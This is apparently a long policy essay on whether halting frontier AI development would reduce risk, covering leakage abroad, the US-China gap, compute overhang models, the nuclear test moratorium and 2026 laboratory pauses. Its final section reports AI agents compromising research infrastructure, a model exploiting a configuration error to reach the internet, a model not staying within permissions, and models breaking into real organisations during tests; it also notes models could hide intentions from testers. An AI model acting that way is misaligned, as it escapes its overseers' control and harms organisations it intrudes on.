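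Singapore is a small country with cheaper land nearby, and it restricted buildings but not chips. Companies leaving the United States would easily find land and electricity, but an export ban would make chips harder to get. Smugglers do get around such bans, however. AEI, an American think tank, describes a congressional hearing in April 2026 at which the chairman cited a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100 chips, 5,000 times as many as their draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

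Work can also move to less careful companies in the same country. This is most likely when restraint is voluntary, because the companies that agree to stop are probably the ones that worry most about safety, and their staff, customers and investors can go to competitors. A legal ban on new data centres would instead protect companies that already had plenty of computing power from newcomers, regardless of how careful either group was.

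Anthropic has already changed a voluntary commitment because of this problem. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that stops while others are close behind may lose its influence over how they build AI without making anyone safer, but this argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models. The decision shows that voluntary promises are fragile, but it is little evidence of how much work would have moved elsewhere. Anthropic still delayed training its latest model later that year, so it had not ruled out slowing down.

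AI development could also move into military programmes if a law exempts national security. Sanders's data-centre bill contains no such exemption, though Congress could easily add one to win votes. Military developers might guard their models better against theft, but outside researchers would have little chance of finding out whether the models were safe.

Some work could also continue in secret. The largest training runs are hard to hide, but smaller ones are easier, and better algorithms gradually allow smaller runs to produce more powerful models. Developers might also stay in their own country and use computers in another over the internet.

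### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

Economists who study climate policy call the share of a restricted activity that reappears elsewhere "leakage". Suppose a law removes 60 units of frontier AI work from the country that passes it, and 15 of those units reappear in other countries. The leakage is 25%, and total work worldwide falls by 45 units.

If each unit carries one point of risk in its original location and m points after it moves, total risk changes by 15m − 60, so it falls as long as m is below 4. For example, total risk falls by 30 points if the moved work is twice as risky and rises by 15 if it is five times as risky. In general, the law increases total risk only if moving the work multiplies its risk by more than 1 divided by the leakage.

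| Leakage | Units that reappear, out of 60 | Increase in risk per unit that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 10 times |
| 25% | 15 | 4 times |
| 50% | 30 | 2 times |
| 80% | 48 | 1.25 times |

A very dangerous destination matters less if little work goes there. Suppose nine of the 15 units go to foreign companies and become twice as risky, four go to military programmes and become three times as risky, and two go underground and become six times as risky. Together they carry 18 + 12 + 12 = 42 points of risk, less than the 60 that the law removed.

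This favours partial restrictions more than their critics usually acknowledge, but leakage is likely to grow as companies build data centres abroad and find other sources of chips. If it rose from 25% in the first year to 80% in the fifth, a law that made the world safer at first could end up making it more dangerous. A restriction might even cause more work than it removed, if a foreign government saw it as an opportunity and started a large programme of its own.

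The calculation also assumes that each unit of work adds to the danger separately. That may be wrong for superintelligence, because most of the risk could come from whichever developer builds it first. The risk would then depend on who is ahead and for how long. If the 15 units that moved produced the first superintelligence, stopping the other 45 would have done little to reduce the risk.

### How long one country could stop alone

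The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Both figures appear in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how a government might slow AI down. Scher and colleagues expect a halt by the United States alone to gain only about six months.

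On these estimates, the United States would keep its lead after a three-month halt but lose it after a two-year halt. The data-centre moratorium is hard to compare with these halts because it would slow American progress without stopping it. It could easily last for years, since Congress would have to pass laws on everything from jobs to electricity bills before it ended. If American progress fell to half its present speed while Chinese companies, starting six months behind, kept to theirs, the Chinese companies would gain half a month every month and catch up after a year.

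If a partial restriction slowed only American companies, it is unclear whether Chinese companies could maintain their pace. *America First*, an essay on Substack, points out a tension between two common claims: that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down, and that Chinese companies have made progress largely by copying American models. If Chinese companies depend on copying, slower American progress would slow them too, perhaps without any treaty.

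The AI Futures Project's estimates fall between these two views. If the leader stopped, a rival four to eight months behind would catch up in that time at full speed, but would never overtake the leader if it could only copy. The estimate of a year implies that the rival would slow down considerably but still catch up.

What a country stops also affects how well it keeps its lead. In Gan's model, a developer uses half its computing power to make models more capable, and its total computing power doubles every six months. If it pauses that work for a year, it will have four times as much computing power and can resume at the original pace with an eighth of it instead of half. The work is still a year behind, but the rest of the computing power is available for safety research.

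A pause in training works only if computing power keeps growing during it. The data-centre bill would instead let companies keep training but stop them from adding chips. According to this model, a short pause in training would therefore be a better use of a limited lead than a long ban on construction. But the computing power added during the pause could also allow a sudden jump in capability when training resumes.

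### How close is China?

Estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI in 2026 range from almost nothing to several months or more. China has "nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to a Stanford University summary quoted in Fortune (2026). Stanford compares the two countries on many things besides their best models, including research citations, so this isn't an estimate of how long China would need to catch up. The United States still had more top models, with 50 to China's 30.

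British government researchers estimated the delay more directly, though only for hacking. According to The Washington Post, they found that a Chinese model released in June was about as good at hacking as American models from four to seven months earlier. The year before, the delay had been six to ten months. Chan told a congressional committee in April that China's best models were "several months or more" behind. Both estimates roughly match the AI Futures Project's four to eight months. If the delay keeps shrinking, the United States will have less time for a halt of its own in 2027 than it had in 2026.

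The difference in computing power is larger. In an earlier forecast, the AI Futures Project put the United States' computing power at about five times China's. If American computing power stopped growing, China's would have to double more than twice to match it. But national totals can be misleading, because a single project needs a lot of chips in one place. The forecast put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15% and OpenAI's at 5–10%. If China gathered a 10% share into one national project, as it does in the forecast, that project could compete with either company long before China as a whole caught up with the United States.

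Chinese planners expect matching American chip production to take ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Until then, they accept somewhat weaker models and hope to win by applying AI faster. This dependence on scarce chips is the best reason to expect low leakage at first. Purser warns that the dependence won't last, because long export bans encourage China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently.

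China's aims also affect how risky the displaced work would be. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services, and do not aim to build human-level AI. If so, slower American progress might lead to more Chinese factory software and little extra work on superintelligence. But Chinese companies may aim for superintelligence. In late 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion of investment.

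### Two partial restrictions in American biology

The United States has restricted research on its own before, and two cases in biology suggest how much the type of restriction matters.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The research remained legal, so scientists could use newer lines with other funding. Some bought duplicate equipment to avoid using federally funded equipment on the newer lines. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field, and work also continued abroad. The restriction moved a good deal of research to other funders and lasted until 2009, when President Obama, who disagreed with it, lifted it.

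In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a stricter review for such experiments. It is unclear how much research moved elsewhere in those three years. Critics later accused the National Institutes of Health of funding gain-of-function work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, but the agency denied that the experiments met its definition. An AI law would lead to similar arguments about what counts as a frontier model and about American funding of work in other countries.

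The restrictions on stem cell and gain-of-function research both applied to government money, which AI companies hardly need, so a similar funding rule for AI would achieve almost nothing. The stem cell case probably also makes moving work elsewhere look easier than it would be under a legal limit on AI training, because a biology laboratory costs far less than a frontier data centre and doesn't depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips. The gain-of-function pause is more encouraging for campaigners because, although it was temporary and covered only one country's funding, it ended with a new safety rule in place.

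### Would a rival choose to stop too?

The case against one state stopping alone assumes that its rival will keep going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uses game theory to argue that a state might stop out of self-interest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

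In one model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version, the loser gets nothing, even without a catastrophe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by C. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. The decision depends mostly on C, because if C is large enough, a risky victory is worse than a safe defeat.

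The next table shows the results of their formulas for this harshest version, assuming moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The chances of winning are for cases where both states make the same choice.

| State | Pauses if the other pauses, when C is at least | Pauses even if the other races, when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 0.76 | 2.16 |
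| A leader with an 80% chance of winning | 0 (always pauses) | 0.27 |
| Its rival, with a 20% chance | 1.81 | 4.06 |

Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe victory would be good (C = 1). Two equal states would then each pause if they trusted the other to do the same. If one state had a clear lead, it would pause whatever its rival did, and the rival would race to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion, and it is what critics of a partial restriction fear. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good (C = 2), the rival would also prefer to pause, and neither state would need to trust the other.

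Roussel and colleagues' model shows that a race isn't inevitable, but also that the leader may be wrong to expect others to follow its example. But the model defines a pause broadly. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. This is closer to careful development than to the decades-long halt MIRI proposes. The model also includes only two states, which each make one final choice, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a stable moratorium less likely.

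The paper argues that governments have come to fear a loss of control more, and cites the international summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. Some of that evidence is out of date, since the US administration in 2026 was much less receptive to such warnings. The model also has the United States and China agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, but the campaign could change that. If campaigners persuaded Washington but not Beijing, they would make an American halt more likely without giving China any more reason to join it. To avoid this, they would have to make the danger as convincing in China as in the United States.

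## What happens when a restriction on AI development lapses?

A campaign could win a worldwide halt and still fail if governments abandon the halt before anyone has learned to build advanced AI safely. Chips and algorithms would probably have improved in the meantime, so companies could then develop AI faster than before. Critics of a halt fear that this rush would be more dangerous than the steadier progress that would have happened without one.

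A rush is plausible after a restriction lapses, but it probably wouldn't make up all the lost time. Whether it would make a catastrophe more likely depends on how much more dangerous an advance in AI becomes when it happens faster, which nobody has measured. In an economic model where speed makes no difference to that danger, an early halt that lapses after a year slightly lowers the risk of catastrophe, even if safety researchers achieve nothing during it. There are few examples of a rush after a ban on other technologies, although nuclear testing in 1961 and 1962 is a striking one.

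### Where a rush would come from

A halt that only limits the training of new models would leave chipmakers free to keep improving their chips, and companies would still buy chips to run existing AI. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation that a dollar's worth of graphics chips could do doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much computation after ten years. Researchers might also find better algorithms by experimenting on models small enough to be legal. Once the limit lapsed, a company could use all these improvements in its first large training run. The computing power built up by then is called the compute overhang.

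Some of the improvement would reach users during the halt. Existing models often give better answers when they use more computation on a question, so cheaper chips would make them somewhat more capable without any new training.

The main worry about a rush is that it would leave less opportunity for testing. When each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find its faults, correct them and use older, well-understood models to help check the new one. If capabilities jump, they have fewer chances to do this before a mistake becomes irreversible. Everyone else also has less time to adapt, for example by repairing software that a new model can break into.

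In Bostrom's model of testing, an AI system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass a single test one time in five, but would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time if the danger stayed the same. A new test becomes possible in the model each time safety work has cut the danger by a fifth, so a developer who hurries will have run fewer tests before deciding whether to launch.

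A halt adds time before dangerous models exist, which researchers could use for any safety work that doesn't need the newest models. Some opponents of a pause think little such work is worth doing. They point out that before 2020, when safety researchers had no capable language models to study, they mostly produced theory that has been of little use for the systems companies later built. This is a reason to expect less from a halt than its length suggests, but during a halt researchers could still study existing models, which are far more capable than those available before 2020.

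### How much of the lost time would developers make up?

Gan's model of slowdowns calculates what happens in one scenario when a restriction lapses. In the model, an AI laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. Capability rises from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Without a halt, this takes 18 months, an estimate from the AI Futures Project.

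Progress speeds up for two reasons. More capable models are better at AI research, so the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the path as at the start. Computing power also doubles every six months. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, so four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. After t months, computing power has grown by a factor of 2^(t/6), which alone makes research 2^(t/12) times as fast.

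If F is capability and φ(F) is how productive research is at that capability, then

dF/dt = c × φ(F) × 2^(t/12)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by φ(F) gives

dF/φ(F) = c × 2^(t/12) dt

The left side depends only on capability, so raising capability from 0 to 1 takes a fixed amount of research, whenever the laboratory does it. Adding up the right side from month a to month T gives an amount proportional to 2^(T/12) − 2^(a/12).

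Without a halt, the laboratory starts in month 0 and finishes in month 18, so the amount needed is 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83. If a halt stops capability research for the first d months, the finishing month T must satisfy

2^(T/12) = 2^(d/12) + 1.83

For a 12-month halt, the right side is 3.83 and T is 23.2 months. The laboratory finishes about five months late instead of twelve, because after the halt it covers the path in about 11 months instead of 18. The table shows results from the same equation for other halts.

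| Length of halt at the start | Months needed after the halt | Month in which the path ends | Final delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 14.4 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 11.2 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 30.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 months | 1.0 | 61.0 | 43.0 |

In this model a laboratory never makes up all the lost time, but after a long halt it covers the path very quickly. The last row is hard to believe as a forecast because it requires computing power to grow about a thousandfold during the halt and leaves out steps that more chips can't speed up much, such as waiting for one experiment's result before designing the next. But it does show why critics worry more about long halts than short ones.

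After a 12-month halt, research speeds up most at the start, when the extra speed matters least. When the laboratory resumes work, its research is twice as fast as it would have been without the halt, but by the end of the rise in capability it is only about 35% faster. The second half of that rise takes about 2.1 months instead of 2.9. People would have less time to test the most capable models, though they wouldn't have had much time without a halt either.

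### Is the faster path more dangerous?

Gan's model includes two sources of danger. The first grows with time, because a model of a given capability might escape human control in any month that people operate it. The second comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. In the scenario, the total chance of a catastrophe without a halt is 75%, and each source accounts for half the danger.

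That figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and it is high. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5–10%, and that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

To isolate the effect of the rush, suppose that safety research achieves nothing. Gan measures danger as a running total, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% means a total of 1.386. A 12-month halt at the start adds 0.028, because people spend another year with the first model, which is not very dangerous. Afterwards the laboratory spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels, which removes 0.201. The danger from the advances doesn't change, since the laboratory makes the same ones. The total falls to 1.213 and the probability of catastrophe to 70.3%, a drop of 4.7 percentage points.

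In this model, the halt helps only because of the overhang. If computing power didn't grow during the halt, the laboratory would resume at its old speed, and the extra year of waiting would only add danger. A slowdown that produces no safety progress also raises the risk, because people spend more time with each AI model.

The timing of the halt also matters. If it begins after about month 13, the laboratory has to hold an already dangerous model for a year, which outweighs what it gains by moving faster later. When Gan assumes a 36-month path instead, a halt at the start lowers the probability by only 2.3 points, and the turning point comes at month 30.

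This argument depends on an advance being equally dangerous at any speed. Critics of a halt object that faster advances are more dangerous because developers in a rush can't test each model properly. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if they are right.

The advances account for half of the original total, or 0.693, so the whole benefit would disappear if the faster pace made them just 25% more dangerous on average. Research after the halt is about 40% faster than it would be without one, when each stretch of the path is weighted by its danger. If the danger of an advance rose in proportion to speed, the halt would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. Neither assumption has much evidence behind it, so the model can't show whether a rush would do more harm than good. It does suggest that the rush alone would have a modest effect, at least after a one-year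 halt.

Gan also stops counting danger when AI reaches the end of the path, assuming that AI still under control by then can help keep its successors safe. If the danger continued, hurrying through the earlier levels would be less valuable, because people would still face a long period with the most capable models.

### Have other technologies leapt ahead after a ban?

If unused improvements usually caused a rush after a pause, we would expect to see this in other technologies. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the researcher Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for steady improvement, followed by a pause with an outside cause such as a law or a war, and then a burst of progress back towards the old trend as people took advantage of better components. He found no good example.

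The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and drivers who put them in cars raised the record very quickly for two years. But the record did not quite reach its earlier trend, and another pause followed. Few people were trying to break the record, and someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car much earlier if more money had been at stake.

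Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, with a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. But the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. Alcohol is an example of a product legalised again after a long ban. American industry improved a great deal during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, yet Americans drank less afterwards than before. This doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper, though Heninger could not find the prices to check.

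Nuclear power is an example from outside AI of what people expect when a restriction is relaxed. Reactors were becoming cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped make them far more expensive. People who want to relax those rules hope costs will return to the level of the 1960s, perhaps a tenth of today's. They don't expect reactors to become as cheap as they would be now if costs had kept falling for the past six decades.

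AI Impacts concludes that a rush after an AI pause is possible but shouldn't be expected by default. This is useful evidence that an overhang isn't certain, but it has several weaknesses.

Governments rarely ban a technology completely and then lift the ban completely. A search through hundreds of graphs can therefore include very few cases that test whether a rush follows a ban, so finding no rush in them is weak evidence of how often one would occur.

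AI may also depend on computing power more directly than most technologies depend on any one component. In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and progress in the field then accelerated. Neural networks had not been banned, but the case resembles an overhang because gamers had paid for years of improvement in chips before most AI researchers learned to use them.

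Warships are another possible example. Naval treaties between the wars stopped most battleship construction until the end of 1936. The United States then built an enormous fleet within a few years, including many aircraft carriers, whose planes had improved greatly in the meantime. But World War II drove this construction, and probably would have done so without the treaties.

The survey's explanations for the lack of examples also apply less to a halt that has already failed. One explanation is that temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave strict rules behind. That makes a rush less likely when a campaign first wins a halt, but not once the halt has collapsed. Another is that a ban drives away investors and skilled staff, who are slow to return. This could well happen after a long halt that ends quietly. But if the halt collapsed because one country caught another cheating, governments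 would have strong reasons to invest heavily in AI at once.

### Would chips keep accumulating?

A rush after a halt also requires companies to keep making and buying better chips that they can't use to train new models, and AI Impacts doubts that they would. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts could not slow the development of better engines. But AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones, so a halt would remove some of the demand that pays for better chips.

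How much a halt reduced demand for chips would depend on what companies could still do. If customers wanted to use existing models more, companies might serve them with the chips freed from capability research, and keep buying more. A company would also have a reason to stock up on chips if it expected the halt to end within a year, but not if it expected the halt to last for decades. Short halts might therefore produce more overhang per month than long ones.

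The next table shows the effect of slower growth during a 12-month halt at the start of Gan's 18-month path, assuming that computing power returns to doubling every six months once the halt ends.

| What happens during the halt | Months needed after the halt | Month in which the path ends |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power stays the same | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| Computing power doubles | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| Computing power quadruples, as Gan assumes | 11.2 | 23.2 |
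| It quadruples, and better algorithms double what each chip can achieve | 8.6 | 20.6 |

The size of the overhang therefore depends on what the halt restricts. A data-centre moratorium would leave little overhang in the country that adopted it, because companies there could not install more chips, while a limit on training alone could leave a large one.

MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into algorithms, which would make the outcome in the last row less likely, but its approach to chips is less reassuring. Under the plan that Scher and colleagues describe, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, governments would gather them in monitored facilities, and officials would track new ones as factories made them. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, at first through continuous access and later through tamper-resistant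 mechanisms built into the chips. These measures would stop people from misusing chips during the halt, but they wouldn't reduce the number of chips. If the treaty collapsed, the countries hosting the facilities would have large collections of chips ready for training.

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause AI capabilities to rise very quickly when the agreement ends.

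Governments could instead limit chip production or destroy some of the chips. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under a 1987 arms treaty. But people use AI chips at work, unlike missiles, so destroying the chips would take away services that the halt is supposed to leave alone.

### Why growing computing power makes a halt harder to keep

More chips would also make a halt more likely to collapse, as Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Suppose two countries stop developing AI while one is six months behind the other. At the start of the halt, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. Two years later, if computing power had kept doubling every six months, it would need only 5.7 months, because it could use many more chips for the same research.

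The leader would then have less time to discover the cheating and respond. To deter cheating, the two countries would need closer and more expensive monitoring, which would eventually cost more than they gain from the agreement. With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, this happens about 19 months into the halt, once a cheater needs less than 6.9 months to catch up.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, while at twice the cost it would never be worthwhile. At the original cost, it could last about 25 months if both countries also committed to the same verified programme of safety research. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these periods.

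Gan invented the costs and benefits, so the exact number of months means little, but the direction of the effect is more convincing. If a treaty doesn't limit chip production, the growing supply of chips makes secret training easier every year and speeds up the rush that follows if the treaty fails. A limit on chip production would address both problems.

### What happened when nuclear testing resumed

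The nuclear powers once agreed to hold back the development of nuclear weapons by pausing tests, but the arrangement collapsed. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, with no treaty or inspections in place. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests. One of them, on 30 October, was more than three times as powerful as any earlier explosion. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been working on it while it still observed the moratorium. The United States was less ready. It began testing underground within about two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere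 again until April 1962.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain and France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 3 | 50 |

There were about 250 nuclear tests from 1959 to 1962, slightly more than in the previous four years, even though the three original powers tested nothing for most of that time. By this measure, the moratorium did not reduce testing. The number of tests also doubled in 1958 as the moratorium approached, and AI companies that saw a halt coming might similarly hurry to finish their largest training runs. Discussions of overhang tend to leave out this danger.

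The closest parallel with AI is that the moratorium stopped scientists from testing bombs but let them keep designing them, so they had designs ready when testing resumed. A ban on AI training that allowed work on chips and algorithms would have the same gap. But the unused designs weren't the only cause of the rush to test. The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, relations between the superpowers were very bad, and each side's tests gave the other a reason for more. Also, 178 tests in a year don't mean that weapons improved faster than they would have with steady testing.

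The collapse did not end the effort to restrict testing. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The negotiators could not agree on inspections to verify a ban on underground tests, so the treaty left them out, and they continued for decades.

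This partly answers Bostrom's fear that people will refuse a later pause if an earlier one seems to have been pointless. American leaders came to distrust informal pauses, but they accepted a narrower restriction that they could verify. Public alarm about radioactive fallout and the fright of the missile crisis helped bring about the treaty, so it might have happened without the moratorium. Still, the talks that began with the moratorium had given the governments years to work out which kinds of test they could monitor.

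### Sudden and gradual endings

Some moratoria end within a few years and others become permanent. In 1974, biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed most of these experiments under strict guidelines after a conference the following year. The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted three years. By contrast, Germany announced a three-month moratorium affecting its nuclear power stations in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and then phased out nuclear power, closing its last reactors in 2023. Many countries' bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. The moratorium on nuclear tests lapsed after less than three years, but part of it later became permanent.

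An AI halt might become permanent if ending it required proof that a new model was safe, because a capable model could hide its intentions from the people testing it. Officials might also extend a halt if they expected capabilities to leap ahead once they lifted it. More computing power would then accumulate during the extension, making the next decision harder.

Governments that plan the end of a halt can avoid much of the rush. They could raise the limit on training in small steps, or replace the halt with safety rules, as biologists did with recombinant DNA. A laboratory could also return to its original pace and use the extra computing power for safety research, but someone would have to enforce that. When a treaty collapses because countries suspect one another of cheating, nobody is left to enforce a gradual return, and each country has a reason to use every chip it has.

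## Can a failed campaign still slow AI development, and would that reduce risk?

A campaign that fails to win a halt might still delay AI. Residents can stop a company from building a data centre, investors who fear regulation can withhold money, employees can refuse to work on a model, and a company under pressure can pause its training. Campaigners would welcome any of these delays because they assume that more time makes a catastrophe less likely.

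All of this except a pullback by investors happened to some extent in 2026, but the campaign for a halt caused little of it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after security incidents, for weeks at most. Residents blocked data centres mainly because of land, noise, water and electricity. Fear of AI was also one reason people founded several of the companies that build it. Whether a delay reduces risk depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's economic model, a slowdown makes a catastrophe more likely if safety researchers learn nothing during it, and much less likely if their research is productive.

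### Pauses inside the laboratories

OpenAI interrupted its most advanced work twice in 2026. On 20 July it discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service that its training relied on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

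The second interruption, which has also ended, came in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October, after it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations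 during badly configured tests.

Security problems explain these decisions much better than campaigning does. OpenAI attributed its August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking. The dates support this explanation, since the first restrictions began on the day OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, while outsiders had been asking for a pause for more than three years. The campaign may have had a small effect on how the company described its decision. OpenAI used the word "pacing", which AI company employees had used in their open letter in July, but it might have chosen the word anyway.

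The pauses probably delayed AI by less than their length suggests. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays", but also made clear that the summer pause did not stop all research. If OpenAI had stopped all work on making models more capable for the full 25 days of the two pauses, at the start of the 18-month path in Gan's model, the final delay would be only about nine days, because computing power would have kept growing in the meantime.

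OpenAI's new monitoring could slow the company down more than the pauses did. The company estimates that checking its models' actions takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models. If all capability research needed that extra computing power, the 18-month path would take about 19 months. This is an upper estimate, since much of the research doesn't involve running a model that needs monitoring.

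Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI on at least one ranking around the time of the second pause. On 7 September the two companies' leading models were level at 53 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of tests. By the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. But Anthropic released that model two days after OpenAI's pause began, so it must have trained it earlier. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI more, because it left the company without a planned answer to its rival. There is no sign that either pause gave a competitor a lasting lead, though 11 days would be very little time to gain one.

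### Employees and investors

Employees have more power over an AI company than most protesters do, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Their objections led Google not to renew the contract, but Palantir later took on much of the work, so the military still got its software.

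Employees of AI companies don't always want to slow down. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Many of them owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

The July 2026 letter by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies is the clearest case of staff pressure over the speed of development. It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down now. IFP, an American think tank, pointed out that the letter's argument would cover many possible policies. Under the version IFP recommends, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so the government could do everything the letter asked without causing any delay.

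Investors who came to expect a ban might delay AI without meaning to. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $13 billion, or only $4 billion if a new law soon closes it. Building it is worthwhile if the chance of such a law is below one in three. A campaign that raised the chance from 2% to 5% would reduce expected earnings by $0.27 billion, which would deter only investors who were already close to deciding against building.

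The threat of a future ban can speed up construction. Sanders's moratorium would spare existing data centres, so a company that expected it to pass would want to build as much as possible first. Economists have described the same problem in climate policy, where oil producers who expect strict limits later have a reason to pump more now.

There is no sign in 2026 spending that investors were frightened. The largest technology companies were expected to invest more than $800 billion in data centres and AI that year, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The forecast dates from October, two weeks after Sanders proposed banning superintelligence.

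### Blocked data centres

Local opposition has had the largest measurable effect on AI construction. Two groups track it, Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives its count for early 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's count for the following quarter. Random Lengths News reports Heatmap Pro's figures.

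| Period in 2026 | Who counted | What local opposition did | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed 75 projects | about $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed 45 projects | $68 billion |
| July to September | Heatmap Pro | Led to cancellations | about $130 billion |
| Year to early October | Heatmap Pro | Led to cancellations | at least $260 billion |

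These counts can't be added together, because a project delayed in the spring may have been cancelled in the summer. Heatmap Pro considers its own total too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. The total also leaves out some stalled projects in New York and Texas. Random Lengths News says both states have moratoriums, but the Texas measure is a review of how data centres connect to the power grid.

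Opponents have stopped less of the year's $800 billion of investment than the $260 billion figure suggests, because a large project's full cost is spread over several years. Developers also look at more sites than they need, so a company that loses one can build at another. The effect on AI is smaller still, because many data centres mostly do other work.

The cancellations might still cause a shortage of computing power if opposition keeps growing. About half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, and around $1 trillion of planned investment faces serious opposition. In August, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from roughly half a year earlier.

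Campaigners for a halt did not start this movement. Tom's Hardware lists the opponents' main concerns as land, noise, electricity and water, and cites a data centre in Virginia that led to a 76% rise in residents' electricity bills. The movement is also too large and too local to be the work of a few AI safety groups. Its 843 organisations cover every state except Hawaii and held 142 protests in one weekend in July.

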